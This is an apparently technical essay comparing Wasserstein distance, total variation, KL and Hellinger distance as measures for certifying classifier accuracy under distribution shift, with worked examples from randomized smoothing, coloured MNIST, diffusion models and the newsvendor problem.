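Training on a smooth loss can select the less accurate model. Suppose there are two labels, and one classifier gives the right label a probability of 51% on every image, while another gives it 49% on 90 images out of 100 and 99% on the other ten. The first is always right and has an average cross-entropy of 0.67. The second is wrong on 90 images but has a lower cross-entropy, 0.64. If neither classifier's output changes within a distance ρ of any image, their worst-case losses over a W∞ ball of radius ρ are also 0.67 and 0.64, so DRO selects the classifier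 with 10% accuracy. Le and colleagues proved that for any positive radius and any W_p, DRO with cross-entropy can select a classifier with almost no robust accuracy over one with perfect robust accuracy. A low worst-case loss therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate unless the loss is low enough to bound that rate.

Wasserstein DRO can also overfit. Liu and colleagues found that robustness on test data starts to decline partway through training, as it does in ordinary adversarial training. They attribute this to sampling error and combine two kinds of ball to address it. A distribution belongs to their uncertainty set if we can reach it from the training data by a small Wasserstein move followed by a small change in KL divergence. This reduced the overfitting in their experiments. Their theorem also gives a high-probability bound on the loss on new data, but the required sample size can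 grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. They argue that the relevant dimension is much lower than the number of pixels, about 26 for CIFAR-10.

### Adding noise to the input

Kumar and colleagues proved a guarantee for accuracy itself that needs no Lipschitz constant for the network. They use *randomized smoothing*, which adds random noise to each input before the model classifies it. Even if a classifier's answer changes suddenly between neighbouring images, its average accuracy over noisy copies of an image changes only gradually, because neighbouring images have nearly the same noisy copies.

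Let s(x, y) be a score between 0 and 1, such as 1 when the model labels x correctly as y and 0 otherwise. Let S(x) be the distribution of noisy copies of x. The smoothed score is the average over those copies:

s̄(x, y) = E[ s(X′, y) ], where X′ follows S(x)

The theorem needs a function ψ that bounds how different the noise makes two inputs:

TV( S(x₁), S(x₂) ) ≤ ψ( d(x₁, x₂) )

ψ must be increasing and *concave*, meaning that each further unit of distance adds no more than the last. Then, for every Q with W₁(P, Q) ≤ ρ,

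|E_Q[s̄] − E_P[s̄]| ≤ ψ(ρ)

The proof has four steps:

1. Couple P and Q by a transport plan that moves inputs an average distance of at most ρ. A change of label has infinite distance, so the two members of a pair have the same label y, except with probability zero.
2. The difference between the two mean scores is at most the average of |s̄(x₁, y) − s̄(x₂, y)| over the pairs.
3. For each pair, s̄(x₁, y) and s̄(x₂, y) are the means of one score under two distributions, S(x₁) and S(x₂). The total variation bound for scores applies, so they differ by at most TV(S(x₁), S(x₂)), and therefore by at most ψ(d(x₁, x₂)).
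4. Because ψ is concave, Jensen's inequality puts the average of ψ(d) at or below ψ of the average distance. That distance is at most ρ, and ψ is increasing, so the result is at most ψ(ρ).

The argument holds even when the TV between P and Q is 1, as in shift B, because it uses only the TV between noisy copies of an input before and after the shift. The designer controls that TV by choosing the noise. The argument also works for any network, since step 3 assumes only that the score lies between 0 and 1.

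*Concave Certificates* uses Jensen's inequality in a similar way without adding noise. It takes the largest increase in loss that a move of length t can cause at any data point, as a function of t, and finds the lowest concave curve above it. The height of this curve at ρ bounds the increase in average loss over a W₁ ball of radius ρ around the data. If the largest increase is √t, for instance, the Lipschitz constant is infinite because the curve starts out vertical, but the bound at ρ = 0.01 is 0.1. For a deep network, however, one still has to bound the largest increase, which smoothing makes easy.

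### How much accuracy the noise protects

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, the formula for the TV between two Gaussians gives ψ exactly:

ψ(ρ) = erf( ρ / (2√2 σ) )

Here erf is the error function, and ψ(ρ) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies within ρ/(2σ) of zero. With σ = 0.5 and a W₁ of 0.1, it is the probability of falling within 0.1 of zero, which is 0.080. The noisy model can lose at most 8 points of accuracy. The table gives the largest loss, in points, for other values:

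| W₁ | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 68.3 | 38.3 | 19.7 |
| 1 | 95.4 | 68.3 | 38.3 |

More noise always gives a smaller loss, but it also makes the images harder to recognize, so the starting accuracy falls. If noise with σ = 1 lowers a model's accuracy on P by 30 points, the reduced sensitivity may not be worth it.

An adversary limited to an average move of 0.1 could move a tenth of the inputs by 1.0 and leave the rest alone. A move of 1.0 can lower the smoothed score by at most 0.683, so average accuracy falls by at most 0.1 × 68.3 = 6.8 points. The bound on the drop in score rises more slowly as the move gets longer, so by Jensen's inequality this is less than the 8 points the theorem allows. Without noise, moving a few inputs far can do more harm than moving all of them slightly. If every input is exactly 1.0 from the nearest error,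 moving all of them by 0.1 changes no predictions, while moving a tenth of them by 1.0 lowers accuracy by 10 points.

The theorem can also provide the slope that we assumed in the day and night example. Suppose we can change an image's darkness freely, and we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10 to the darkness before passing the image to the model. The noisy model then loses at most 15.9 points of accuracy after shift A and 0.4 points after shift B, provided that each image keeps its label when its darkness changes. A slope of 4 points per unit of darkness gave almost the same limits, 16 and 0.4. But the noise turns many day images into night images, so the original accuracy of 91% no longer applies, and we would have to test the noisy model to find its accuracy before the shift.

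### Distance in transformation space

Adding noise to individual pixels gives poor guarantees for changes that affect a whole image. Few people would notice if every value in a 32 × 32 colour image were brightened by 0.01, but this moves the image by about 0.55 in straight-line distance. With σ = 0.5, the certificate then allows accuracy to fall by up to 42 points.

Kumar and colleagues therefore add noise to the parameters of a transformation instead. A transformation T(x, θ) takes an image x and a list of parameters θ. Their colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue values by 2^θ_R, 2^θ_G and 2^θ_B, then rescales the image so that its largest value is 1. With θ = (1, −1, 0), red doubles and green halves before the rescaling.

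This gives the ground distance based on a single type of transformation, which is infinite if no setting turns one image into the other:

d_T(x₁, x₂) = min { ‖θ‖ : T(x₁, θ) = x₂ }

The transformation must leave the image unchanged when θ = 0, and it must have *additive composability*, which means that applying it twice is the same as applying it once with the sum of the parameters:

T( T(x, θ₁), θ₂ ) = T( x, θ₁ + θ₂ )

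This rules out some familiar edits. If a program adds 0.5 to every pixel and cuts off values above 1, subtracting 0.5 afterwards does not restore the bright parts of the picture. The colour shift avoids this problem by rescaling the values instead.

Because T is additively composable, the bound does not depend on the number of pixels. Suppose x₂ = T(x₁, θ), and let δ be the random noise. A noisy copy of x₁ is T(x₁, δ), and a noisy copy of x₂ is T(x₁, θ + δ). Both apply the same function to random parameters, so by the data-processing inequality, the TV between the noisy images is at most the TV between δ and θ + δ. For colour, δ and θ + δ are Gaussians in three dimensions, while the images have 3,072.

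Their second transformation changes brightness and saturation. Each parameter adds a multiple of the image's mean brightness or mean saturation to every pixel, again followed by rescaling. The noise is uniform between 0 and a for each parameter, the distance is the ℓ1 norm, and ψ(ρ) = min(ρ/a, 1). With a = 12, a shift of 1 lowers accuracy by at most 8.3 percentage points.

### The experiments

Kumar and colleagues trained ResNet-110, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 images with random transformations. To certify a model, they draw labelled images, apply one random transformation to each, and count the correct answers. They use a standard statistical method to turn the count into a lower limit on accuracy, then subtract ψ(ρ) to get the certified accuracy. Certifying a model with 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds. If 90,000 of the answers were correct, the lower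 limit would be about 89.7%, and with ψ(ρ) = 0.080 the certified accuracy would be about 81.7%.

CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images, 10,000 of them for testing, so 100,000 samples must reuse some images with different noise. Repeats reduce the uncertainty due to the noise but not that due to the limited number of images. With 10,000 independent images, 90% accuracy would give a lower limit of about 89.1%, so the difference is small here.

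They compared the certificates with the measured accuracy of networks that had no noise added at test time. For colour shifts and for changes in brightness and saturation, the certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of a network trained on unaltered images. This is strong evidence that the certificates are not vacuous, because they cover the worst distribution in the ball, while the network was tested only on random transformations. For small shifts, certified accuracy was also reasonably close to the measured accuracy of a network trained with random transformations, so some of the advantage over the network trained on unaltered images may come from the training.

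The noise can be extreme. One colour comparison used σ = 10, so a typical random setting multiplies or divides a colour channel by about 2¹⁰. After rescaling, one channel usually dominates and the others are almost black. This much noise gives a strong guarantee, because doubling the red in every image is a shift of at most 1 and lowers accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Other smoothing distributions give the same guarantee at every radius, and for colour shifts one of these certifies an accuracy of 87.1%.

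In *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023) repeated the main tests with a smaller network on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and found similar trends.

The experiments on pixel attacks used Gaussian noise on the pixels and Euclidean distance. The attack on the undefended network first searched for the smallest change that would make the network mislabel each image. It then altered only the images that needed a change smaller than a threshold, so the allowed average change was used on the images that were easiest to attack. Raising the threshold increased the average change. The certified accuracy of the noisy models was far above the undefended network's accuracy under this attack.

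They also attacked the noisy models, which are harder to attack efficiently because a given change succeeds only some of the time. For each image, they tried 16 sizes of change, from 1/8 to 2, and used the largest one whose gain in errors per unit of distance was above a threshold.

The theorem works in both directions, so it also limits attempts to make data "unlearnable". A network trained on such data, in which the pictures have been slightly altered, does well on other altered pictures but badly on clean ones. The alterations could protect personal photographs from being used for training, but they could also let someone sell a useless classifier that passes the buyer's tests. If each alteration is at most ρ in Euclidean distance, the W₁ distance between the altered and clean distributions is at most ρ. A noisy model's accuracy on clean images is then at least its accuracy on altered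 ones minus ψ(ρ).

To test this, Kumar and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images using a separate, fixed network, so that the alteration to one image did not depend on the others. An undefended network had high accuracy on altered validation images but low accuracy on clean test images. With smoothing, the two accuracies were similar even for large alterations, but both were substantially lower than without an attack or noise. The theorem guarantees that good results on altered images carry over to clean ones, but not that results on either will be good, so an attacker can still succeed by making the data hard to learn from.

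### Which model and which shifts the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies to the randomized model, which draws fresh noise for each prediction, so it may give different answers for the same image. It does not apply to the original network without noise, or to a classifier that takes a vote over many noisy copies of the image. Suppose the network is right on 51% of an image's noisy copies before a shift and 49% afterwards. The randomized model's accuracy on that image falls by 2 percentage points, but a vote over enough copies changes from right to wrong.

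The guarantee is also about average accuracy. With a W₁ of 0.1 and noise with σ = 0.5, the 8 points of lost accuracy could all come from one class or one group of users. If that group makes up 8% of the data, the model could fail on it completely without violating the bound.

Labels must stay with their images, so a ball of any radius excludes changes in class frequencies. With a transformation distance, the ball contains only distributions that the chosen transformation can produce from P. A certificate for colour shifts covers a camera that makes every picture slightly redder, but it gives no guarantee if the camera also blurs them.

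## Is Wasserstein distance the right measure for out-of-distribution data?

Kumar and colleagues argue that Wasserstein distance suits out-of-distribution data better than total variation or KL divergence. Their argument has three premises:

1. Out-of-distribution data, by definition, lie outside the support of the training distribution P.
2. If the supports of P and Q do not overlap, TV is 1 and KL divergence is infinite.
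3. Wasserstein distance still measures how far apart P and Q are in that case.

Sinha and colleagues made a more cautious version of the argument in 2017. They wrote that f-divergences are effective when the support is fixed, whereas a Wasserstein ball includes distributions with other supports and so gives robustness to unseen data "in a sense". The argument is still common. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) calls Wasserstein distance particularly powerful for distributions whose supports are distant or do not overlap. *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses W₂ partly because other measures can give a weak training signal when supports do not overlap, a point it attributes to Arjovsky and co-authors' 2017 work on image generators.

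However, a measure can be bad for training and still give the right bound for certification. TV cannot guide training when it stays at 1, as the example of the parallel line segments showed, but a certificate only has to bound a model's performance.

### Out-of-distribution data inside the support

Many researchers use "out-of-distribution" more broadly than the first premise does. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses it whenever training and test data come from different distributions. A new mix of familiar cases then counts as out-of-distribution, even though every case lies inside the support of P.

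Under label shift, the Wasserstein distance that Kumar and colleagues use can be less useful than TV or KL divergence. In the two collections of electrocardiograms described earlier, heart attacks made up 25.1% and 4.3% of cases. If nothing else differed, the TV between the collections would be 0.21 and the KL divergence of the second from the first would be 0.16. Their Wasserstein distance would be infinite, because it does not allow probability to move between labels.

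The premise also does not fit some of the paper's experiments. The pixel attack leaves an image unchanged if fooling the model would require too large a change. The unchanged images are still in the support of P, and TV is at most the share of images that the attack alters.

Ye and colleagues tried to measure how much of a shift comes from new features. They trained a network to tell which of two datasets an image came from, then estimated each dataset's distribution over eight features the network extracts. *Diversity shift* is the part of the total variation that comes from features found in only one dataset. *Correlation shift* measures how much the relationship between shared features and labels differs between the two datasets. Both measures range from 0 to 1.

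Most of the datasets they examined had mainly one kind of shift. PACS tests a model on one style of picture, such as sketches, after training it on other styles. Measured with a ResNet-18 network, its diversity shift was between 0.56 and 0.97 and its correlation shift was almost zero. Coloured MNIST is a set of handwritten digits in red or green. Colour predicts the label in the training data, and the link reverses in the test data. Coloured MNIST's diversity shift was almost zero and its correlation shift was between 0.58 and 0.68. These are rough estimates, since some other networks gave PACS a diversity shift above 1, the highest possible value. But the contrast between the two datasets is large, and only PACS comes close to matching the first premise.

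Whether data are out-of-distribution also depends on what the model was trained on. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, does well on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, two common out-of-distribution benchmarks of sketches and other artistic renditions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) found that this is largely because CLIP's training data already contained such pictures. The benchmarks are out-of-distribution for a model trained on ordinary photographs, but not for CLIP.

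### Coloured digits and partly new data

Weber and colleagues used a version of coloured MNIST in which the training and test images do not overlap. In training, the digits 0 to 4 are green and 5 to 9 are red, and in the test set the colours are swapped. The model has to classify which group a digit belongs to. It learns to use colour to do this, so it is perfect on the training set and fails on the test set.

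Whether the supports overlap depends on how we describe the images. If we compare whole images, the change is a covariate shift without overlap, because a green 3 is never the same image as a red 3. It becomes a concept shift with complete overlap if we record only the colour. Both sets contain red and green digits in similar proportions, but red used to mean a high digit and now means a low one.

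To study less extreme shifts, Weber and colleagues mixed the two sets. The mixture Π has weight γ on the training distribution P and weight 1 − γ on the test distribution Q:

Π = γP + (1 − γ)Q

The mixture's Hellinger distance H from P is √(1 − √γ). This follows because 1 − H² is the integral of the square root of the product of the two densities. Where P has probability, the mixture's density is γp, so the integral there is ∫√(p · γp) = √γ. Elsewhere p is zero, so the integrand is zero.

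| Share of recoloured digits | TV | Hellinger distance | KL(Π‖P) | KL(P‖Π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.07 | infinite | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.23 | infinite | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.54 | infinite | 0.69 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | infinite | infinite |

The recoloured digits lie outside the support of P, but TV and Hellinger distance still rise steadily with their share. The complaint about KL divergence is justified in one direction, since KL(Π‖P) is infinite whether 1% or 100% of the digits are recoloured.

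Weber and colleagues describe their certificates for these mixtures as quite tight, and the formula for the Hellinger bound explains why. If a model makes no errors under P and the test set is large enough to ignore sampling error, its certified error rate on the mixture is exactly 1 − γ, the share of recoloured digits. The model's actual error rate is also 1 − γ if it gets every recoloured digit wrong.

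The bound would be much looser for a better model. Suppose a model classifies digits by shape and has an error rate of 2% whatever their colour. Its error rate on an equal mixture is still 2%, but the upper limit is 64% from the Hellinger certificate and 52% from the TV bound. The certificate was tight for the first model because that model does about as badly on the new data as any model could.

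Such a pessimistic bound can still be useful when little of the data is new, as in the earlier example where only one image in 10,000 was foggy.

### What a total variation of 1 means

The second premise is a mathematical fact, but it counts against TV only if a better answer is possible. Suppose Q lies entirely outside the support of P. We could change a model's answers on every input from Q without affecting any test result on P. So the model's accuracy on Q could be anything from 0% to 100%, whatever its results on P. TV is 1 in this case, so the bound it gives on accuracy is vacuous, which is correct if we know nothing else about the model.

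*Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia, 2025) makes a similar point about groups of users. If a developer can test an app only on users in Hong Kong but wants to release it in New York, it is mathematically impossible to certify the app for the new users without assuming some limit on how much the two groups differ.

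A small Wasserstein distance does not by itself limit how much a model's accuracy can drop. Shift B, which darkens every image slightly, has a W₁ of 0.1, but a model could be right on every image at 0 and 10 and wrong on every image at 0.1 and 10.1. If we assume nothing about the model, the only guarantee over a Wasserstein ball of positive radius is also vacuous. Wasserstein certificates avoid this by limiting how sharply the model's output can change with its input or by adding noise to the input. If these certificates differ from TV bounds that assume nothing about the model, it is therefore misleading to attribute the difference to the distance alone.

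Weber and colleagues compared their Hellinger certificate with two Wasserstein certificates on a shift that moves every input by the same vector, which seems ideal for Wasserstein distance. The data came from a mixture of Gaussians, and the models were small networks of varying width and depth. One of the Wasserstein certificates, from Sinha and colleagues, quickly became vacuous as the shift grew. Both Wasserstein certificates also became looser as the networks grew more complex, while the Hellinger certificate hardly depended on the network.

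The Hellinger certificate could do this because Gaussian data are spread out, so the original and moved data overlap. For a single Gaussian with standard deviation σ, moving every input by a distance d gives

H² = 1 − exp(−d² / (8σ²))

For a model with a 5% error rate, the certificate is then non-vacuous for moves of up to about 3.5σ. If the data are tightly concentrated, σ is small and the certificate covers only tiny moves.

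### Restoring overlap with noise

If real data are too concentrated to overlap, a developer can spread them out by adding noise. Gaussian noise gives every distribution a positive density everywhere, so any two distributions overlap once we add it to both. In shift B, for example, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the darkness of every image reduces TV from 1 to at most 0.04, and KL divergence from infinity to at most 0.005.

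The smoothing theorem of Kumar and colleagues depends on this effect. They explain that if the Wasserstein distance between P and Q is small, the two still overlap a lot after noise is added. Their Wasserstein certificate is therefore also a total variation certificate for noisy data.

Coloured digits give an extreme case. One transformation that Kumar and colleagues study rotates every colour in an image around the colour wheel, and their noise is a random rotation over the full circle. A green 3 and the same 3 in red then have the same distribution of noisy copies. If two sets contain the same handwritten digits in different colours, the noise reduces the TV between them from 1 to 0. Every model then has the same accuracy on both sets, and for this kind of shift the certified accuracy is the same at every Wasserstein distance. But the noise also removes the colour information, so a model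 that relies on colour can only guess, while a model that relies on shape can still do well on both sets.

Luo, Chada and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Diffusion Models under Distribution Shift*, use noise to turn a Wasserstein distance into a bound on KL divergence. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually turns data into noise, and generates new data by running the reversed process. In the version they study, the process at time t shrinks each data point by a factor of e^(−t/2) and adds Gaussian noise with variance 1 − e^(−t). If P_t and Q_t are the noisy versions of P and Q, then

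KL(Q_t‖P_t) ≤ W₂(P, Q)² / (2(e^t − 1))

To prove this, pair the points of P and Q by any coupling. Each pair of points x and y becomes a pair of Gaussians with the same variance, and the KL divergence between them is

e^(−t) · ‖x − y‖² / (2(1 − e^(−t)))

KL divergence is convex, so the divergence between P_t and Q_t is at most the average of this quantity over all pairs. The coupling with the smallest average squared distance gives W₂².

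| Time t | Bound on KL divergence when W₂ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0 | infinite |

With less noise, the bound grows without limit. This is unavoidable, since P and Q may not overlap at all before the noise.

A real model also has to learn P from a finite sample. Let P̂_t be the noisy distribution that it learns. Luo and colleagues prove that

KL(Q_t‖P̂_t) ≤ W₂(P, Q)² / (e^t − 1) + D₂(P_t‖P̂_t)

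D₂ is the *Rényi divergence* of order two, which equals log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence. It measures how badly the model has learned the original data, while the Wasserstein term accounts for the shift. More training data can reduce the Rényi term. But Luo and colleagues prove that, for small shifts, every method has an error at least proportional to the square of the Wasserstein radius on some distribution in the ball.

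Overlap alone may also not be enough. Adding noise to a finite sample gives a density that is positive everywhere, but it can be so small in poorly sampled regions that the Rényi divergence becomes very large. Their method therefore mixes a broad Gaussian into the sample before adding the noise, which limits the density ratio. The final guarantee covers noisy data, as the smoothing certificate does, so it does not bound the KL divergence for clean images.

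### Shifts with the same Wasserstein distance

The third premise is true of the parallel line segments, whose Wasserstein distance shrinks as they approach each other. But Wasserstein distance can be infinite when supports do not overlap. Kumar and colleagues' colour transformation can only multiply the red in an image. A pure green digit has no red, so swapping the colours of the digits is an infinite shift. If we measure the shift by rotation around the colour wheel instead, the same swap is a third of a turn.

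Even when W₁ is finite, it can be the same whether a few inputs move far or many move slightly, as in the earlier comparison of day and night images. These shifts can have very different effects on accuracy. Suppose all the data start at 0. Moving 1% of the data to 100 gives W₁ = 0.01 × 100 = 1, and moving all of the data to 1 also gives W₁ = 1.

| | Rare change | Common change |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | 1 | 1 |
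| W₂ | 10 | 1 |
| Total variation | 0.01 | 1 |
| Largest fall in accuracy for any model | 1 point | 100 points |
| Largest fall if accuracy changes by at most 4 points per unit | 1 point | 4 points |
| Limit from W₁ and the same slope | 4 points | 4 points |

The rare change cannot lower accuracy by more than one point, because 99% of the data have not changed. The W₁ bound allows a drop of four points because it treats a move of 100 units as a hundred times as harmful as a move of one unit. That makes sense for some losses, such as when a model predicts a number and its error grows by 1 for every unit an input moves. Both changes then raise the average error by 1. But a predicted label can only go from right to wrong, however far the input moves.

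An intermediate bound in Kumar and colleagues' proof distinguishes the two changes. Before they apply Jensen's inequality, the bound is the average of ψ(d), where d is the distance an input moves and ψ(d) is an upper limit on the TV between noisy copies of the original and moved inputs. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10, ψ(1) is 0.04 and ψ(100) is almost exactly 1, so the average is 0.01 for the rare change and 0.04 for the common one. The final theorem uses ψ of the average distance instead, which is 0.04 for both changes.

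We could keep the sharper bound by using ψ(d) as the ground distance. The result is still a Wasserstein distance, but no single move can count for more than 1. It behaves much like W₁ for short moves and like TV for long ones.

The measure that Aolaritei and colleagues use, which ignores moves of up to ε, also distinguishes the two changes. With ε = 1, it is 0.01 for the rare change and 0 for the common one.

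*When Environments Shift* (2026) uses this measure to plan safely in changing environments. Its method is based on conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a threshold that a new error should stay below with a chosen probability. If a share ρ of the data may move anywhere, the method raises the percentile used for the threshold by ρ. If all the data may move by up to ε, it adds the largest increase in error that such a move could cause. For the rare change, a threshold at the 95th percentile would move to the 96th. For the common change, it would stay at the 95th percentile but rise by the most that a move of one unit can add to the error. An engineer who knows only that W₁ is 1 cannot tell which adjustment to make.

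### When Wasserstein distance is the better choice

Wasserstein distance is the better choice when a shift changes most data points only slightly, as when a new camera darkens every image a little. The ground distance must be small for this kind of change, and the model's performance must vary gradually with its input, either by design or because noise is added. TV would be close to 1 for such a shift, so it would give no useful guarantee unless noise were added.

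If familiar cases only become more or less common, an f-divergence fits better than Wasserstein distance. Similarly, Najafi and colleagues use f-divergences when the proportions of known types of user change, and Wasserstein distance when new types appear. In their example, people on the coast often photograph the sea, but people in the mountains have to travel to do so.

Data can be too far from the training distribution P for Wasserstein distance to help. If every image moves by 10 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the smoothing certificate allows accuracy to fall by almost 100 percentage points. Moving every image by 20 gives a larger Wasserstein distance but practically the same certificate. For data this far from the training set, a developer needs labelled examples from the new distribution Q or a stronger assumption about the model.

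## How one model receives different robustness claims

Shift A raises the share of night images from 10% to 50%. Under this shift, a developer can truthfully guarantee that the day and night model's accuracy will be at least 51%, 71% or 0%, depending on the distance measure and on what the developer can prove about the model.

The table gives the guaranteed accuracy when each ball is just large enough to include the shift. L is the maximum change in accuracy per unit of darkness, so L = 0.05 means 5 percentage points per unit.

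| Bound | What the developer must prove | Shift A | Shift B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Accuracy under P | 51% | 0% |
| KL(Q‖P) | Accuracy under P | 52% | 0% |
| W₁ with L = 0.05 | Accuracy under P and L | 71% | 90.5% |
| W₁ with L = 1 | Accuracy under P and L | 0% | 81% |
| W₁ with L = 100 | Accuracy under P and L | 0% | 0% |
| Actual accuracy | | 75% | unknown |

W₁ is 4 for shift A and 0.1 for shift B. With L = 0.05, accuracy can fall by up to 20 points after shift A and by up to half a point after shift B. With L = 100, the bound is vacuous for both shifts.

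For shift A, the Wasserstein bound is stronger than the total variation bound only if L is below 0.1. For shift B, total variation guarantees nothing, so the Wasserstein bound is stronger whenever L is below 9.1. A developer who has proved that L is at most 1 therefore gets the stronger guarantee from total variation for shift A and from Wasserstein distance for shift B. The Wasserstein guarantee also depends on how tight a limit the developer can prove. If accuracy never changes by more than 5 points per unit but the developer can only prove a limit of 100, the guarantee is still 0%.

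### Which of two models looks more robust

The measure can also change which model a developer prefers. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) calculates how quickly the worst-case loss rises as a very small ball grows. For KL and chi-squared divergence, the rise depends on the variance of the loss. For total variation, it depends on the gap between the largest and smallest losses, and for W₁, on the steepest slope from any data point.

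Suppose 45% of images have a darkness of 0, 45% have 0.1 and 10% have 10. Models X and Y have the same average loss, but X performs poorly at night and Y is sensitive to slight darkening. Each model's loss changes linearly between these three darkness values and is constant outside their range.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at 0, 0.1 and 10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 |
| Average loss | 0.15 | 0.15 |
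| Rise in a KL ball of radius 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| Rise in a TV ball of radius 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Rise in a W₁ ball of radius 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.010 |

Model Y looks more robust under KL divergence and total variation, and model X under W₁. Model Y is the better choice if the new data will contain more night images. If a new camera will darken every image by 0.1, model X is better, because its loss hardly changes while model Y's rises to about 0.195.

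### What the worst case looks like

The choice of measure also determines which new cases a guarantee must cover. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) derive exact worst-case formulas for total variation, KL, chi-squared and W₁ balls in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty*. They apply all four to a single control problem, in which an agent chooses actions without knowing exactly which state each will lead to. They warn that equal radii "need not describe comparable perturbations".

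Suppose a robot has always ended up in places worth 10 points, but near a cliff where the value drops steeply to 0. In a KL(Q‖P) or chi-squared ball, the worst average value is 10 at every radius, because these balls exclude outcomes that have never occurred and the robot has never fallen. In a total variation ball of radius 0.1, a tenth of the outcomes can go over the cliff, so the worst average is 9, however far away the cliff is. In a W₁ ball of radius 0.1 metres, the worst average depends on that distance. If the cliff is half a metre away, a fifth of the outcomes can reach it and the worst average is about 8. If it is two metres away, the worst average is about 9.5.

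*Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats total variation and Wasserstein sets separately from divergence sets for this reason.

Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, compared worst-case distributions in the newsvendor problem. A seller buys stock before knowing the demand, and loses 1 for each unsold unit and 1 for each unit of unmet demand. They generated 50 or 500 past demands between 0 and 100, either from a binomial distribution centred on 50 or from a geometric distribution, in which low demand is the most common. They set each ball's radius so that the ball would contain the true distribution with a probability above 95%.

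They compared a Wasserstein ball with one based on *Burg entropy*, which is KL divergence taken as KL(P‖Q). As the fog example showed, this order lets Q include values that the data lack. For the binomial data, the worst distribution in the Wasserstein ball had smooth tails and two humps, one at low demand and one at high demand. The worst distribution in the Burg ball was lopsided, with a large spike at a demand of exactly 100 that became huge when there were only 50 observations. The geometric data also produced spikes at the upper limit.

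The spike appears because Burg entropy does not depend on how extreme a new value is. Moving 5% of the probability to a demand that never occurred in the data gives a divergence of about 0.05, whether that demand is 60 or 100. The seller's cost, however, depends heavily on the demand. If the seller stocks 50 units and demand follows the binomial distribution, the average cost is about 4.0. Moving 5% of the probability to 100 raises it to 6.3. With the same data and radius but an upper limit of 200, the 5% could move to 200 and raise the average cost to 11.3.

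In a W₁ ball, moving 5% of the probability from 50 to 100 uses up 2.5 of the radius, and moving it to 200 uses up 7.5. The cost changes by at most 1 per unit of demand, so the average cost cannot rise by more than the radius, whatever the upper limit.

Gao and Kleywegt conclude that the Wasserstein ball is likely to give more realistic worst cases. This is convincing for the newsvendor, whose cost grows with demand, but matters less for classification accuracy, where every error counts the same. The experiment also used KL divergence in only one direction. With KL(Q‖P), the worst case would have no spike at an unobserved demand of 100, but it would also exclude a demand of 57 if that value were missing from the 50 observations.

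Their other example concerns the brightness of a photograph, with grey levels from 0 to 255. A poor camera records a low-contrast version of a scene. The ball around the recorded grey-level histogram should include the true histogram but exclude that of an image too dark to show much detail.

| Distance from the recorded histogram | True image | Very dark image |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 5.05 | 2.33 |
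| W₁ | 30.7 | 84.0 |

Any KL ball that includes the true image also includes the very dark image, but a W₁ ball of radius 50 includes only the true image.

### One shift with two sizes

Certificates based on Wasserstein and Hellinger distance are easier to compare when the size of the same shift is known under both. Weber and colleagues' Gaussian experiment, described in the previous section, meets this condition because every input moves by the same vector. The vector's length is the Wasserstein distance, and for a fixed mixture it also determines the Hellinger distance.

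The certified loss was based on Jensen–Shannon divergence because it is smooth enough for the Wasserstein methods. All the certificates approached the ordinary loss as the shift shrank to zero. Only the Wasserstein certificates loosened noticeably as the networks grew, because provable limits on a network's sharpness are usually weaker for larger networks.

Hellinger distance does not always give the tighter certificate. Suppose a model has a 5% error rate on data from a single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Moving every input by 1 gives a Hellinger distance of 0.34, and the Hellinger certificate limits the error rate to 43%. A Wasserstein certificate is tighter if the developer can prove that the error rate changes by less than 38 percentage points per unit of distance. If the standard deviation is 0.1 instead, the same move gives a Hellinger distance of almost 1, and the Hellinger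 certificate gives no useful limit. The Wasserstein distance is still 1, so a Wasserstein certificate that uses the same bound per unit is unchanged.

The Hellinger certificate also does not account for smoothness. Two networks with the same mean and variance of loss get the same certificate, even if the shift barely affects one and makes the other fail completely.

For large networks, it may not be possible to choose between distances. Weber and colleagues could not apply the Wasserstein certificates to the image and text models in their other experiments because those models do not meet the certificates' assumptions.

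### Averages, individual users and rates

Two guarantees can also differ in what they limit. In the federated setting that Najafi and colleagues study, a developer sends a model to many users' devices, and each device reports the model's loss on its own data. The developer may want to limit the average loss, or the share of users whose loss is above some threshold. A model with a 10% average error rate could be wrong 10% of the time for everyone, or always right for 90% of users and always wrong for the rest.

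| Shift between groups of users | Average loss | Share of users above any threshold |
|---|---|---|
| f-divergence | proved | proved |
| Wasserstein | proved | tested but not proved |

Najafi and colleagues plotted Wasserstein bounds on the share of users in their experiments, and the bounds held, but they leave the proof to future work. The paper's abstract mentions both measures and both kinds of guarantee together, so a reader could easily assume that it proves all four combinations.

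For an f-divergence, the coin-flip formula for error rates also gives the largest possible share of users with a loss above the threshold, when applied to users instead of individual cases. If that share is 5%, it can reach 17.3% in a new network within a KL radius of 0.1, without accounting for sampling error.

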